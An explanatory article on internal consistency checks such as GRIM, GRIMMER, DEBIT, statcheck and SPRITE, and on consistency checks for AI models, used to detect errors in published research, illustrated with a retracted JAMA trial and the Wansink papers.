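# Internal consistency checks as partial verifiers of expert claims

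## What an internal consistency check is

An internal consistency check tests whether the parts of a claim, or several answers from one source, can all be true together. For example, if the slices of a pie chart add up to 130%, they cannot all be correct. The check requires only the data the claimant has supplied and very little knowledge of the subject, so people use it when they cannot judge the answer itself. Readers run such checks on published research, and engineers run them on software and AI systems when they have no answer key. The check is a partial verifier, which means it can show that some claims are faulty but cannot show that a claim is correct.

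Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, described a layperson who must decide which of two rival experts to believe but lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert first. She has no opinions of her own in the field that she could fairly use to judge them. John Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on experts "blind". Goldman was less pessimistic and looked for evidence that a novice could gather about the experts themselves, much as a juror can ask whether an eyewitness was really at the scene and how good her eyesight is. His setup also allows a more modest check, because a novice who can tell that the two experts contradict each other needs no training in the field to know that she cannot reasonably believe both.

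A consistency check applies that bit of knowledge inside a single claim. This is possible because most claims state more than they need to, whereas a single number stated once leaves nothing to compare. Suppose a clinical trial with 240 participants reports that 61.7% were women. The count of women must be a whole number, and 148 out of 240 is 61.7%. If the paper had printed 61.6%, something would be wrong, since 147 women make 61.3% and there is no whole number between 147 and 148. The GRIM test applies the same idea to printed averages. Forecasts can also have this redundancy. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 40% chance of no rain has made a mistake, whether or not it rains.

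### The general form

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the idea a form that covers all these cases. Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be some questions and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ their true answers, which perhaps nobody knows. A check consists of a relation *P* among the questions and a relation *Q* among the answers, both simple enough for a person to verify, such that

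*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⟹ *Q*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ).

A source *f* gives the answers *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ) to the same questions. If *P* holds for the questions but *Q* fails for the answers, at least one answer is wrong, because the true answers would satisfy *Q*.

An internal consistency check can show that a model's answers contain an error without showing which answer is wrong or what the right answer is. Fluri and colleagues imagine a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. A team must survive the group stage to win the tournament, so Argentina's chance of surviving it must be at least as high as its chance of winning. If the model puts the chance of surviving at 40%, at least one of its answers is wrong, but the 50% may be too high, the 40% may be too low, or both may be far off.

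Printed tables follow the same pattern. For example, the questions might be "how many participants?", "how many women?" and "what percentage were women?". *P* is the condition that all three questions concern the same group of people, and *Q* is the condition that the number of women divided by the number of participants equals the percentage, allowing for rounding.

Software engineers have worked this way since 1998, when T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, explains it with a program that squares numbers. A tester may not know the square of some long number, but she knows that putting a minus sign in front of the number should leave the square unchanged, so she can run the program on both and compare the results. The method is attractive because one such relation yields as many tests as anyone wants to run,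 with no answer key. But a pass can mean little, because a broken program that returns 7 for every input passes all of these tests.

### Sound checks and complete checks

A check is sound if it fails only when something is wrong, and complete if it fails whenever something is wrong. The minus-sign test is sound but far from complete, because the program that always returns 7 passes it.

We can't expect a consistency check to be both sound and complete. A check that failed all wrong answers and no right ones would amount to an answer key, and people use consistency checks because they don't have one. Completeness alone is easy to get but useless, since a check that fails every claim is complete. So designers usually settle for soundness, as Fluri and colleagues did by choosing relations that hold without exception. They accepted finding fewer errors so that every violation would be a real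 error.

Soundness also matters to the layperson because the failure of a sound check ends the argument. If the relation behind the check holds only most of the time, the expert can reply that this case is an exception, and the layperson again faces a claim she cannot judge.

False alarms also wear out the people who have to read them. Meyer, in *Soundness and completeness*, gives the "golden rule" of tools that scan programs for bugs: "false alarms kill an analyzer". (His own word for freedom from false alarms is "completeness", which is confusing but not unusual. A talk abstract from SPLASH (2016), a programming conference, warns that "sound" means reporting only true bugs in one branch of program analysis and catching all bugs in another.)

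A relation that is only approximately true can produce many false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 tests on three language models, now several generations old, using relations such as "if you paraphrase the input, the answer should stay the same". In one case GPT-4 had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it gave different verdicts on two wordings of the same problem. Anyone could see that one verdict was wrong without knowing the right one. But when the researchers checked over 900 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. In many of the others, the paraphrase had changed the meaning, or the two answers were worded differently but both acceptable. The false-alarm rate was similar to that in earlier work on older language software, which suggests that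 the relations cause the problem, not the particular models.

Even a strict relation gives a sound check only where *P* holds. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) makes this point about software, where a violation may come from a fault in the program or from a relation that does not fit the input, and engineers have to work out which by hand. Similarly, in the trial with 240 participants, three people left the question blank, so the printed figure of 61.6% is correct for 146 women out of 237. It looks impossible only if the reader assumes that it covers all 240 participants.

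### A trial with swapped labels

In December 2018 the medical journal JAMA published a randomized trial from Johns Hopkins on patients hospitalized with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition for which people often return to hospital. Half of the 240 patients entered a three-month program in which nurses helped them and their families manage the disease, and the other half received usual care. The main outcome was the number of hospital stays and emergency visits for the disease over six months, and the program seemed to cut that number by about half.

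It had done the opposite. According to Aboumatar and Wise's *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error* (2019), the original file marked the two groups as 1 and 2, and someone reversed them when recoding them as 0 and 1, so the program's patients became the usual-care patients and vice versa. The analyst ran some test programs, but their output showed only a variable named "arm", without labels identifying the groups. The corrected abstract, which Johns Hopkins reprinted in Medicine Matters' *Effect of a Hospital-Initiated Program Combining Transitional Care and Long-term Self-management Support* (2019), has the same numbers for the main outcome, swapped between the groups.

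| Hospital stays and emergency visits per patient | Published in 2018 | Corrected in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.72 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.97) | 1.40 (1.01 to 1.79) |
| Usual care | 1.40 (1.01 to 1.79) | 0.72 (0.45 to 0.97) |
| Size of the difference | 0.68 (0.22 to 1.15) | 0.68 (0.22 to 1.15) |
| P value | .004 | .004 |
| Conclusion | The program helps | The program harms |

A careful reader with a calculator would find no inconsistency in the 2018 column. The difference between 1.40 and 0.72 is 0.68, as printed. An interval from 0.22 to 1.15 implies a standard error of about 0.24, so the difference is about 2.9 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of .004, as printed. The numbers in the 2019 column are just as consistent.

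Swapping the names of two groups in a table doesn't change the means or standard deviations reported. It reverses the sign of the difference between the groups, but an ordinary two-sided p-value doesn't depend on that sign. Any check that treats the two groups alike must therefore give the same result for both versions of the table. The two versions lead to contradictory conclusions, so at least one conclusion is false, and a pass doesn't help anyone decide which.

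Redundancy did not help here because the recoding error came before all the calculations and changed every result together. A typing mistake changes one number and leaves related numbers alone, so they no longer agree. The group sizes did not reveal the error either, since each group had 120 patients. Judging the results by their plausibility would not have helped, because the false result was more believable than the corrected one, which the authors called "paradoxical".

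Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, considers two experts who take the same test. If their answers differ, they cannot both have a perfect score, but nothing follows if they agree, since both may be entirely right or entirely wrong. He also counts how many evaluations consistency can exclude. Suppose someone labels ten items, four as "a" and six as "b", and nobody has the key. An evaluation here consists of the number of true "a" items and the number of correct answers of each kind. There are 286 possible evaluations before the answers are seen, and the split of four and six leaves 35. These still include a perfect score, if the key has four "a" items, and a score of zero, if it has six and every label is reversed. He notes that consistency alone gives no reason to prefer one label over another.

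### Errors that matter and errors that fit

After finding the swap, the Johns Hopkins team rechecked the whole study and found that they had also left out two hospital stays and summarized the patients' medications wrongly in a table. A bare count of these errors is a poor measure because only the swap affects the conclusion about whether the program works. The swap is a consequential error, meaning one that, once corrected, would change a paper's main conclusion or a decision based on it. Doctors might have based decisions on the original result, since NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes research for clinicians, reported the benefit in 2018. It later had to report that the corrected analysis shows harm.

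The swap is also a consistent error, meaning a wrong conclusion whose parts all fit together, so that no internal check fails. In another consequential error, the analysts gave the worst possible quality-of-life score to patients who died after the six-month study ended, when they should have treated those scores as missing. With both mistakes corrected, the reported gain in quality of life disappeared, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Simple arithmetic would not have exposed the scoring error either, because an average that includes some wrong scores is still a possible average.

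Reach is the share of consequential errors that a check can detect. It differs from the share of papers that fail the check. If a check found a misprinted percentage in half of all papers, but none of the misprints affected a conclusion, it would have a high failure rate and a reach of zero. No internal check can detect consistent errors, so the method's value depends heavily on how common they are among consequential errors.

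Other procedures can catch what internal checks miss, but each needs information that the source doesn't contain. One is comparison with an anchor, a fact established independently of the source. In response to the error, the Johns Hopkins Biostatistics Center began to require analysts to check the group assignments in their programs against a list that the trial team supplies separately. Checking against this anchor would have exposed the swap at once.

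Re-running the analysis requires the data, and it can miss errors made before the point where the re-run starts. Running the same code on the prepared data file would have given the same wrong answer, because the groups in that file were already reversed. Aboumatar and Wise write that the team also repeated the data preparation, and that two biostatisticians programmed the analysis independently.

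Replication means running a new study on new patients, so it can be done without the original file or code. A second trial might well have found harm. But readers would then have had two trials with opposite results, and they would have thought different patients or nurses a more likely explanation than a reversed column.

People agree on this logic but disagree about what the checks are worth. Some think a failed check is reason enough to act, because it proves something is wrong without access to the data. Others think printed summaries leave out too much and that someone must see the underlying data before trusting a result. Still others think coherence is itself evidence of truth, so a pass should raise a reader's confidence. They disagree on four questions: what share of consequential errors the checks catch, whether consistent answers from AI systems are more often right, what happens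 once authors or models learn to pass the checks, and what is needed besides consistency to establish that a claim is correct.

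## How checks find impossible numbers in a published paper

Most papers don't include their data, but they do report summary statistics calculated from it, such as means, standard deviations, counts and test results. A single dataset has to account for all these numbers. Sometimes no possible dataset could, and a reader can prove this with a calculator.

### Means of whole numbers

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) explains the simplest check with an invented study on whether a soft drink makes people believe that pigs can fly. Twenty-eight students drink it and rate their belief with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the reported mean is 5.19. The ratings are whole numbers, so their total must be one too. A mean of 5.19 is impossible because 5.19 × 28 is 145.32, and the nearest whole-number totals, 145 and 146, give means of 5.18 and 5.21 when rounded to two decimal places.

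GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", where granularity is the gap between one possible mean and the next. With 28 people, the gap is 1/28, or about 0.036, so most two-decimal numbers are not possible means. There are 100 two-decimal numbers from 5.00 to 5.99, but only 28 whole-number totals (140 to 167) give a mean in that range. GRIM therefore catches 72% of errors that replace the true mean with a random two-decimal number.

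Many psychological measures average several questions into one score, which makes the gaps smaller. Three questions answered by 28 people produce 84 whole numbers, so the possible means are only 1/84 apart. The documentation page scrutiny's *GRIM*, which belongs to a software package for such checks, gives the general formula. For a mean with *D* decimals, from *N* people who each answered *L* questions, the chance of catching a random wrong mean is

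max(0, (10ᴰ − *N* × *L*) / 10ᴰ).

For means with two decimals, this gives the following chances.

| People | One question | Average of two questions | Average of three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 28 | 72% | 44% | 16% |
| 50 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 75 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 100 people the possible means are 0.01 apart, so every two-decimal mean is possible and GRIM can't catch any errors. But experimenters usually report means for subgroups, and a study of 300 people may have several groups of 50, which GRIM can still test. It can also test percentages with one decimal in samples of up to 1,000, because a percentage like the impossible 61.6% of women among 240 participants is a fraction with three decimals. If a paper has several errors, GRIM is more likely to catch at least one. Brown and Heathers calculate that if someone mistypes six means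 from a sample of 75, all six will pass only 17.8% of the time.

The formula slightly overstates what GRIM can catch at some sample sizes. A mean of exactly 3.125 may appear as 3.13 or 3.12, depending on the software's rounding rule, so a fair reader accepts both. With 80 people, so many means fall exactly halfway between two hundredths that every two-decimal number becomes acceptable, and GRIM catches nothing, although the formula gives 20%.

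More importantly, real errors are often not random numbers. An average of the wrong whole numbers is still a possible average, as with the quality-of-life scores in the Johns Hopkins trial. GRIM therefore works best on errors that enter after the averaging and on made-up means.

A GRIM failure proves a reported number impossible only if the reader has the right sample size and scoring method. Blank answers can explain a failure, as they did with the percentage of women, and so can the scoring. If each student's score averages three questions, a mean of 5.19 is possible, because 436/84 is 5.190. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint without peer review, describes a dispute over scoring in experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic treated each score as a single rating and found several impossible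 means. The experimenters replied that each score averaged two or three ratings, which made some of those means possible.

Missing decimals cause a similar problem. In the preprint's example, a mean of 3.4 from 16 people passes the check if it was rounded to one decimal place, but fails if it was 3.40 with the final zero dropped.

Some papers give only the total sample size. The scrutiny page describes one with 40 participants in two groups, whose means were 5.3 and 4.71. The second mean is impossible for a group of 20. Bauer and Francis, who examined the paper, tried uneven splits and found that 17 and 23 would work. The software also tries each split in reverse and finds two more that work, 19 and 21, and 16 and 24. The failed check therefore rules out equal groups, but the means could still be correct.

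### Standard deviations and yes/no answers

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers spread around their mean, and it too can take only certain values when the answers are whole numbers. In *The GRIMMER test*, Anaya (2016) used a computer to list the possible variances (squared SDs) for small sets of whole numbers. For five people, the only variances below 1 are 0, 0.16, 0.24, 0.4, 0.56, 0.64, 0.8 and 0.96, and each is possible only with certain means. A variance of 0, for example, requires five identical answers, so the mean must be a whole number. Anaya found that the decimal parts of the variances repeat in a fixed pattern for nearly every sample size, although he had no proof that they must.

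In a 2018 blog post, Allard replaced the computer search with algebra. Rearranging the usual formula for the SD of *n* answers gives

sum of the squared answers = (*n* − 1) × SD² + *n* × mean².

The left side must be a whole number, because squares of whole numbers are whole. It must also match the sum of the answers in being even or odd, because squaring a whole number doesn't change whether it is even or odd.

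Allard's example comes from a study of pizza eaters by Brian Wansink's food research laboratory at Cornell. Eighteen people rated how guilty they felt about the amount they had eaten, with a reported mean of 3.44 and SD of 2.47. The mean passes GRIM, since 62/18 is 3.444. An SD that rounds to 2.47 lies between 2.465 and 2.475, so the squares of the answers must add up to between 316.9 and 317.7. The only whole number in that range is 317, but the sum of the squares must be even because the answers add up to 62, an even number. The SD of 2.47 is therefore impossible. The nearest possible sums, 316 and 318, give SDs of 2.45 and 2.48.

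Allard also ran his test on about 11 million combinations of mean, SD and sample size, with samples of 5 to 50 people. GRIM ruled out 76% of them, and the SD test ruled out another 12%, about half of the remainder. The SD test is weaker when the SD is large, because taking the square root of the variance puts the possible values closer together.

For yes/no answers the restriction is much tighter. If researchers code "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the mean *p* is simply the share of people who said yes. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the sum of the squares equals the sum of the answers. Allard's equation then leaves only one possible SD:

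SD = √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *n*/(*n* − 1)).

The check based on this formula is called DEBIT, short for "descriptive binary test". An example in scrutiny's *DEBIT* has 1,683 people, a mean of 0.19 and an SD of 0.35. The formula gives an SD of 0.39, or 0.40 at most after allowing for rounding, so the pair is impossible. GRIM could not test this mean because the sample is far too large, but DEBIT works at any sample size. DEBIT is weakest when responses are evenly divided. In a large sample, every mean from 0.43 to 0.57 gives an SD that rounds to 0.50, so a mean that is wrong by a few hundredths can easily pass. Heathers, who devised DEBIT with Brown after a whistleblower sent them some criminology papers, calls it "great when it applies", but says it seldom does.

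### Test results and confidence intervals

A t-test is a common way to compare two groups. It produces a number *t* (the difference between the means divided by its standard error) and a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance were involved. The p-value can be calculated from *t* and the degrees of freedom, which for two groups are the total number of people minus two. Papers usually print all three numbers, so any reader can recalculate the p-value from the other two.

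Suppose a paper reports *t* = 2.10 with 26 degrees of freedom and *p* = .02. If the test was two-sided, the correct p-value is about .046, so the printed .02 is inconsistent with the other two numbers. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since any *t* from 2.095 to 2.105 gives a p-value between .045 and .046. But a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, would halve the p-value to .023, which rounds to .02. A reader therefore has to look for any mention of one-sided testing before calling this an error.

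Rounding matters more when *t* is reported to only one decimal place. *Willingness to Share Research Data* gives the example of *t* = 2.3 with 15 degrees of freedom and *p* = .034. Recalculating from exactly 2.3 gives .036, but the unrounded *t* could be anywhere from 2.25 to 2.35, so any p-value from .033 to .040 is consistent with the reported *t*.

A program called statcheck automates this check. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* describes how it looks for a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a p-value in American Psychological Association format, then recalculates the p-value. The program can't read results in other formats. When researchers ran it on 220 papers for *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy*, it found nothing to test in 46. *statcheck*, an article about the program, explains that a mismatch counts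 as "gross" if recalculating would change whether the result is statistically significant. The usual cutoff is .05, so a mismatch between .02 and .046 is not gross.

A paper's conclusion may hold even when the reported and recalculated p-values differ greatly. One of the philosophy papers reported a chi-squared statistic (another common test result) of 9.8 with 120 degrees of freedom and *p* = .002. The recalculated p-value is 1, which would mean no evidence of any effect. But with one degree of freedom, a statistic of 9.8 gives *p* = .002. The authors may have written the number of participants in place of the degrees of freedom, in which case the reported p-value was correct.

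Combining checks can help a reader work out which number is wrong. Brown and Heathers imagine two groups of 44 people with means of 5.36 and 4.77 and SDs that give *t* = 2.31. If someone types 5.63 instead of 5.36, the mean fails GRIM. It also gives *t* = 3.36 instead of the printed 2.31, so a typing mistake is the likely explanation.

An impossible mean that does match its printed *t* is harder to excuse, because statistical software calculates *t* from the individual answers. In the flying-pigs example, the imaginary authors had added 0.40 to one mean and subtracted 0.40 from the other, which raised *t* from 1.40 to 3.56. (The preprint also gives the honest means, and one of them is 4.27 for 27 people. This is impossible too, since 115/27 is 4.26 and 116/27 is 4.30. Evidently the mistake is easy to make.)

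Medical papers often report a ratio instead, such as an odds ratio of 1.50, which means that the odds of an outcome are 1.5 times as high in one group as in the other. A 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty around the ratio, and the ratio must lie inside that interval. *Examination of CIs in health and medical journals from 1976 to 2019* collected ratios by text mining and discarded 0.7% of those in abstracts and 0.9% of those in full texts because the ratio lay outside the interval.

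A stricter check is possible because software usually calculates these intervals on a logarithmic scale, where they extend equally far on both sides of the estimate. The ratio must then equal the square root of the product of the two limits. An odds ratio of 1.50 with an interval from 1.10 to 2.05 passes, because √(1.10 × 2.05) is 1.50. A ratio of 1.80 with the same limits lies inside the interval but fails the stricter check. The interval also implies a p-value of about .011, which a reader can compare with the reported one. Some statistical methods produce intervals that are lopsided on the logarithmic scale, and for those a reader can check only that the ratio lies inside the interval.

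### Rebuilding the data

GRIM and GRIMMER don't use the minimum and maximum of the scale, which can rule out many results. Suppose ten people answer on a scale from 1 to 5 and their mean is 4.8. Their answers add up to 48, two below the maximum of 50. Either two people answered 4 or one answered 3, and everyone else answered 5, so the SD must be 0.42 or 0.63.

*Recovering data from summary statistics* (Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, 2018) introduced SPRITE, a program that takes the ends of the scale into account. It uses the mean, the SD, the sample size, and the lowest and highest possible answers. SPRITE starts with a random set of answers that has the printed mean. Then it repeatedly picks two answers and raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, which leaves the mean unchanged but changes the SD. It keeps the changes that bring the SD closer to the printed value and stops when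 the two agree. Running it many times produces many data sets that could have led to the printed summary.

A user can also give SPRITE facts from elsewhere in the paper. One of Wansink's studies reported that 401 men gave steak or beef a mean rating of 3.2 out of 5 as a comfort food, and that 77% of them rated it 4 or 5. The sample is too large for GRIM. SPRITE finds no set of ratings that fits both figures, and in this case arithmetic proves that none exists. The mean would be lowest if the 77% was rounded up from 76.5%, all of those men chose 4, and everyone else chose 1. Even then it would be 3.295, which rounds to 3.3.

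More often, SPRITE does find solutions, and readers then have to judge whether they are plausible. In another of Wansink's studies, 45 schoolchildren took an average of 19.4 carrots at lunch, with an SD of 19.9. Heathers and colleagues found no solution unless some children took about 40 carrots, and with that as the maximum, nearly every child took either 40 or none. Raising the maximum made the split less extreme, but it meant that some children took a number of carrots that is hard to believe.

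The journal later published a correction explaining that the "carrots" were matchsticks, each a quarter of a carrot. Forty of them make ten carrots, which is a lot but not absurd. The counts had always been possible, and knowing the unit made them much more believable. But the correction also changed the children's ages and every mean in the table, so it hardly showed that the original numbers were right. The journal then retracted the paper, citing a problem with how it described its funding.

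SPRITE doesn't search every possibility, so its failure to find a solution is strong evidence, but not proof, that none exists. Exhaustive programs such as CORVIDS and CLOSURE can settle the matter, though CORVIDS slows down sharply as samples grow. Jung (2025) made CLOSURE available in the software package *unsum*. Its documentation gives an example of 80 people answering on a scale from 1 to 5, with a mean of 3.5 and an SD of 1.8. Exactly 2,215 sets of answers fit, and even the least spread-out of them have a large group at each end of the scale. If the printed numbers are right, opinion must have been polarized, which would be odd for ratings of a mild soup but not for answers to a divisive moral question.

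Heathers and colleagues also warn against treating the share of solutions as a probability. If SPRITE finds 50 possible sets of ages and only one includes a 36-year-old, this doesn't mean there was a 2% chance that the study included a 36-year-old.

### Impossible and improbable results

The steak rating is impossible, while the carrot counts are only improbable. Calling a result impossible also requires assumptions, but they are facts about how the researchers ran the study, such as whether people answered in whole numbers. Once those facts are settled, luck can't explain the number. Luck is always a possible explanation for an improbable result, so the reader has to judge how much luck is too much.

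Wansink's study of self-refilling soup bowls shows how hard that can be. Twenty-three people ate from ordinary bowls. Their guesses of how much they had eaten averaged 8.2 ounces, and nine of them guessed 16 or more. Those nine account for at least 144 of the roughly 189 ounces guessed, which leaves about 3 ounces each for the other 14. To match the SD as well, SPRITE has to put the nine guesses at or very near 16. Heathers and colleagues find this cluster unrealistic. But 16 ounces is a US pint, a round figure that people tend to guess, so the cluster may be less strange than it looks.

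Baseline tables in randomized trials raise the same problem. Trials assign patients to groups at random, so the groups should differ a little in age, weight and other characteristics before treatment starts. If they are too alike, someone may have invented the patients. Suppose a trial has two groups of 50 and the patients' ages have an SD of 10 years. The difference between the groups' mean ages then has a standard error of 2 years, so the difference will be under half a year about one time in five. If a trial reports ten independent characteristics, all ten would match that closely by chance only about once in 10 million trials.

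The characteristics are never quite independent, because heavier patients also tend to have higher blood pressure, for example. If all ten rose and fell together, the probability would go back up to one in five. The true figure lies in between, and a table of means and SDs doesn't show where. Trial design also matters, since some trials deliberately balance the groups on age or sex. A person who screens 5,000 honest trials should expect to find about five with a pattern that occurs once in 1,000.

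The evidence is much stronger when many trials come from one source. Carlisle's method, as *Statistical inconsistency* summarizes it, tests whether the p-values for baseline differences across many trials are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected under random assignment. According to Heathers and colleagues, his 2012 analysis of 168 trials was instrumental in confirming fraud by Yoshitaka Fujii, who had more than 180 papers retracted by 2018. An unusual table in a single trial is a reason to ask questions. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* tested a program that flags such tables, and some of the flagged papers contained a simple table error or did not report a randomized trial.

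The table below lists what each check requires and gives one error that it would miss.

| Check | Inputs | What a failure proves | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIM | Mean, sample size, number of questions averaged | The mean, the sample size or the assumed scoring is wrong | Averaging the wrong column of whole numbers |
| GRIMMER | The same, plus the SD | No whole-number answers have this mean and SD together | Printing 2.45 instead of 2.48 in the pizza study |
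| DEBIT | Mean, SD and sample size for yes/no data | The mean and SD can't describe the same answers | Swapping the codes for yes and no, which turns a mean of 0.19 into 0.81 with the same SD |
| P-value recalculation | Test statistic, degrees of freedom, p-value, one-sided or two-sided | At least one of the printed numbers, or the stated type of test, is wrong | Entering every participant twice, since the resulting *t* and p-value still agree |
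| Ratio against its interval | Ratio, both limits, method used for the interval | The ratio or a limit is wrong | Reversing the groups, which turns 1.50 (1.10 to 2.05) into 0.67 (0.49 to 0.91) |
| SPRITE and exhaustive searches | Mean, SD, sample size, lowest and highest possible answers | If an exhaustive search finds no solution, the inputs can't all be right; if every solution looks absurd, nothing for certain | Made-up answers with an ordinary spread |
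| Baseline similarity | Means, SDs and group sizes for several characteristics | Nothing for certain, only that the table is unlikely under stated assumptions | Made-up patients from a random number generator |

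## The view that a failed check is reason enough to act

The people who built these checks think a failure is reason enough to act, even for a reader with no data, no training in the field and no opinion about the author's honesty. Michèle Nuijten, a psychologist at Tilburg University who helped develop statcheck, compares the program to a spellchecker. She gives the example of a paper that reports a significant difference between two groups, "t(58) = 1.91, p < .05". The correct p-value is .06, which is above the usual cutoff of .05. Peer reviewers let such mistakes through, but the program finds them in seconds, and one researcher reported checking a manuscript on her phone.

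### Flags that turn out to be wrong

Speed is only useful if most of the flags are right. Nuijten puts statcheck's accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%, depending on the settings, for the roughly 60% of results it can read. When errors are rare, though, a program can be highly accurate even if many of its flags are wrong. A reader's comment below Nuijten's article breaks down one comparison with hand-checking. The program flagged 29 real inconsistencies and 19 correct results, missed 5 inconsistencies and passed 632 correct results. Its accuracy was 96.5%, but 40% of its flags were wrong, and a program that never flagged anything would have been 95% accurate.

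The false alarms seem to have come from very few papers. According to *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, one paper printed seven p-values as .000, which statcheck counted as errors and the human checkers did not. There is some reason to count them as errors, since these p-values are never exactly zero. Eleven results in two other papers used a statistical correction that the program didn't recognize.

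The same article also reports a hand check of every result that statcheck flagged in a larger sample of psychology papers from 2012. Only 40 of 377 flags were false, or 11%. Among the gross mismatches, where recalculating changes whether a result is significant, 14 of 58 were false, or 24%. The most serious flags were therefore less reliable than the rest. One-sided tests partly explain this, because a correct one-sided p-value of .03 looks like a misprinted .06.

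Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design*, tested statcheck on 187 short lines of made-up results. It often misread unfamiliar statistics as chi-squared. For example, it read an R² (the share of variation that a model explains) of .3 as a chi-squared of .3, recalculated the p-value as 1 and reported a gross error. But his main complaint is that statcheck misses some results entirely, such as those with a semicolon in place of a comma or an effect size printed before the p-value.

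Böschen concludes that nobody should use statcheck to look for errors. Because he wrote his example lines himself, they show what can go wrong but not how often it does in real papers. The hand-checked samples support the milder conclusion that someone should read a flagged sentence before complaining about it, which takes a minute or two.

### The GRIM survey

Brown and Heathers tried their test on articles from three leading psychology journals, published from 2011 to 2015. They searched for the word "Likert", the name of a common type of rating scale, and took at most 100 articles from each journal, 260 in all. They set aside 189, mostly because the articles had no whole-number data or the groups were too large. Of the 71 they could test, 36 had at least one impossible mean or percentage.

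They rated 15 of the 36 as minor cases, with one or two wrong numbers that probably came from typing mistakes and hardly affected the conclusions. Another five had a few inconsistencies that might affect the main results, or results that made no sense as described. The remaining 16 had many inconsistencies, and in some of them more than half of the testable numbers were impossible.

Brown and Heathers then asked for the data behind the 21 more serious cases. Eight authors sent data, and a ninth checked the numbers and confirmed a mistake. Five refused, two never replied, four offered to help but sent nothing, and one had left academia and could not be reached. Two of the refusals had identical wording.

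All nine papers had at least one real reporting error, but most of the causes were mundane. In six of them, at least some of the impossible means arose because the printed sample size differed from the number of people included in the mean. One author had excluded several participants from the analysis but still counted them in the total. Another had lost the final data file in "a number of computer crashes" and had only an early version. Brown and Heathers had misread one paper by mistaking an average of several questions for a single question, although that paper did have errors elsewhere.

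Two cases were worse. In the first, a spreadsheet formula had selected the wrong cells, so that the mean and SD of one group were included as data points in the other group. In the second, the authors had run some of their tests on the wrong means. The journal had already published a correction to that paper, but it missed most of the problems, and Brown and Heathers thought there was a strong case for retraction. They reported that two of the nine papers needed extensive corrections in their preprint, and three in the abstract of the published version.

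This is good evidence that GRIM failures are usually real errors. It is much weaker evidence that they point to serious ones, because Brown and Heathers didn't request data for any of the papers that passed. They mention an older survey by Wolins, who asked 37 authors for data in 1962, received data from nine, and found gross errors in three cases. GRIM didn't exist then, so he can't have picked those authors for failing it, yet the proportion with serious errors was about the same as among the GRIM failures. Nine papers on each side are too few to settle whether failing GRIM makes serious errors more likely, but a larger comparison of this kind could.

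### Innocent explanations

A GRIM failure can also come from the reader's assumptions. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* adds several cases to the disputes over scoring and missing decimals described earlier. Researchers may calculate ages from dates of birth and keep the fractions, but critics often test average ages as if everyone's age were a whole number. Some quality-of-life scores are weighted sums, which needn't be whole numbers either.

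The preprint also describes a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, with 40 people in each group. The self-esteem score was the sum of eight yes/no answers, and two of the reported means were 5.67 and 5.77. The nearest whole-number totals, 227 and 231, give exactly 5.675 and 5.775. The preprint calls both means "borderline" failures because the usual convention rounds them up to 5.68 and 5.78. Brown and Heathers would have passed them, since they accept an exact half rounded in either direction. The journal later retracted the trial after concerns about the data and p-values. Critics were therefore right to be suspicious, but these two means were poor evidence.

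Authors can also round in ways that readers would not guess. In *Numerical Inconsistencies in Dubois, Rucker & Galinsky (2012) v2*, Charlton (2022) examined a psychology paper with impossible means in two of its studies. David Dubois, who had collected and analyzed the data, sent him the data for Study 3, which showed that Dubois had always rounded down, so that 2.357 became 2.35. This explained the impossible means in that study.

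Charlton then went back to Study 1, which had 45 means from nine groups of unknown size. He tried every group size from 15 to 25. With ordinary rounding, 82% of the means were possible. With a mixture of ordinary rounding and rounding down, 91% were, apparently leaving four unexplained. The true figures may be higher, because the code printed in his appendix counts a mean as possible only if at least two group sizes would produce it, when one is enough. All 45 means may be possible when each is checked separately.

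Rounding can't explain the paper's other problems. Study 6 divided a total effect of .41 into an indirect part, which works through another variable, and a direct part. The indirect part was .52 × .35, or about .18. In an ordinary regression on the same people, the direct part would then be .23, but the paper gives −.10. Many of the p-values also fail to match their test statistics. The authors had known about these mismatches since the paper came out and had tried to publish a correction, but the journal declined it.

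### The pizza papers

Innocent explanations become harder to believe as inconsistencies accumulate. In *Statistical heartburn*, Van der Zee, Anaya and Brown (2017) examined four papers from Brian Wansink's laboratory at Cornell. They had noticed a blog post in which Wansink described how the papers came to be written. All four seemed to describe the same two weeks at an Italian restaurant, where diners paid either $4 or $8 for a lunch buffet and then answered questions about the meal. None of the papers mentioned that the others used the same data.

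Some of the errors were visible without a calculator. One table gave means of 2.25 and 3.92 for a group of ten people. A whole number divided by ten has at most one decimal place, so any such mean printed with two must end in zero. The group sizes in that table added up to 89, although the reported total was 95 diners, and the degrees of freedom in the text implied 86 or 87.

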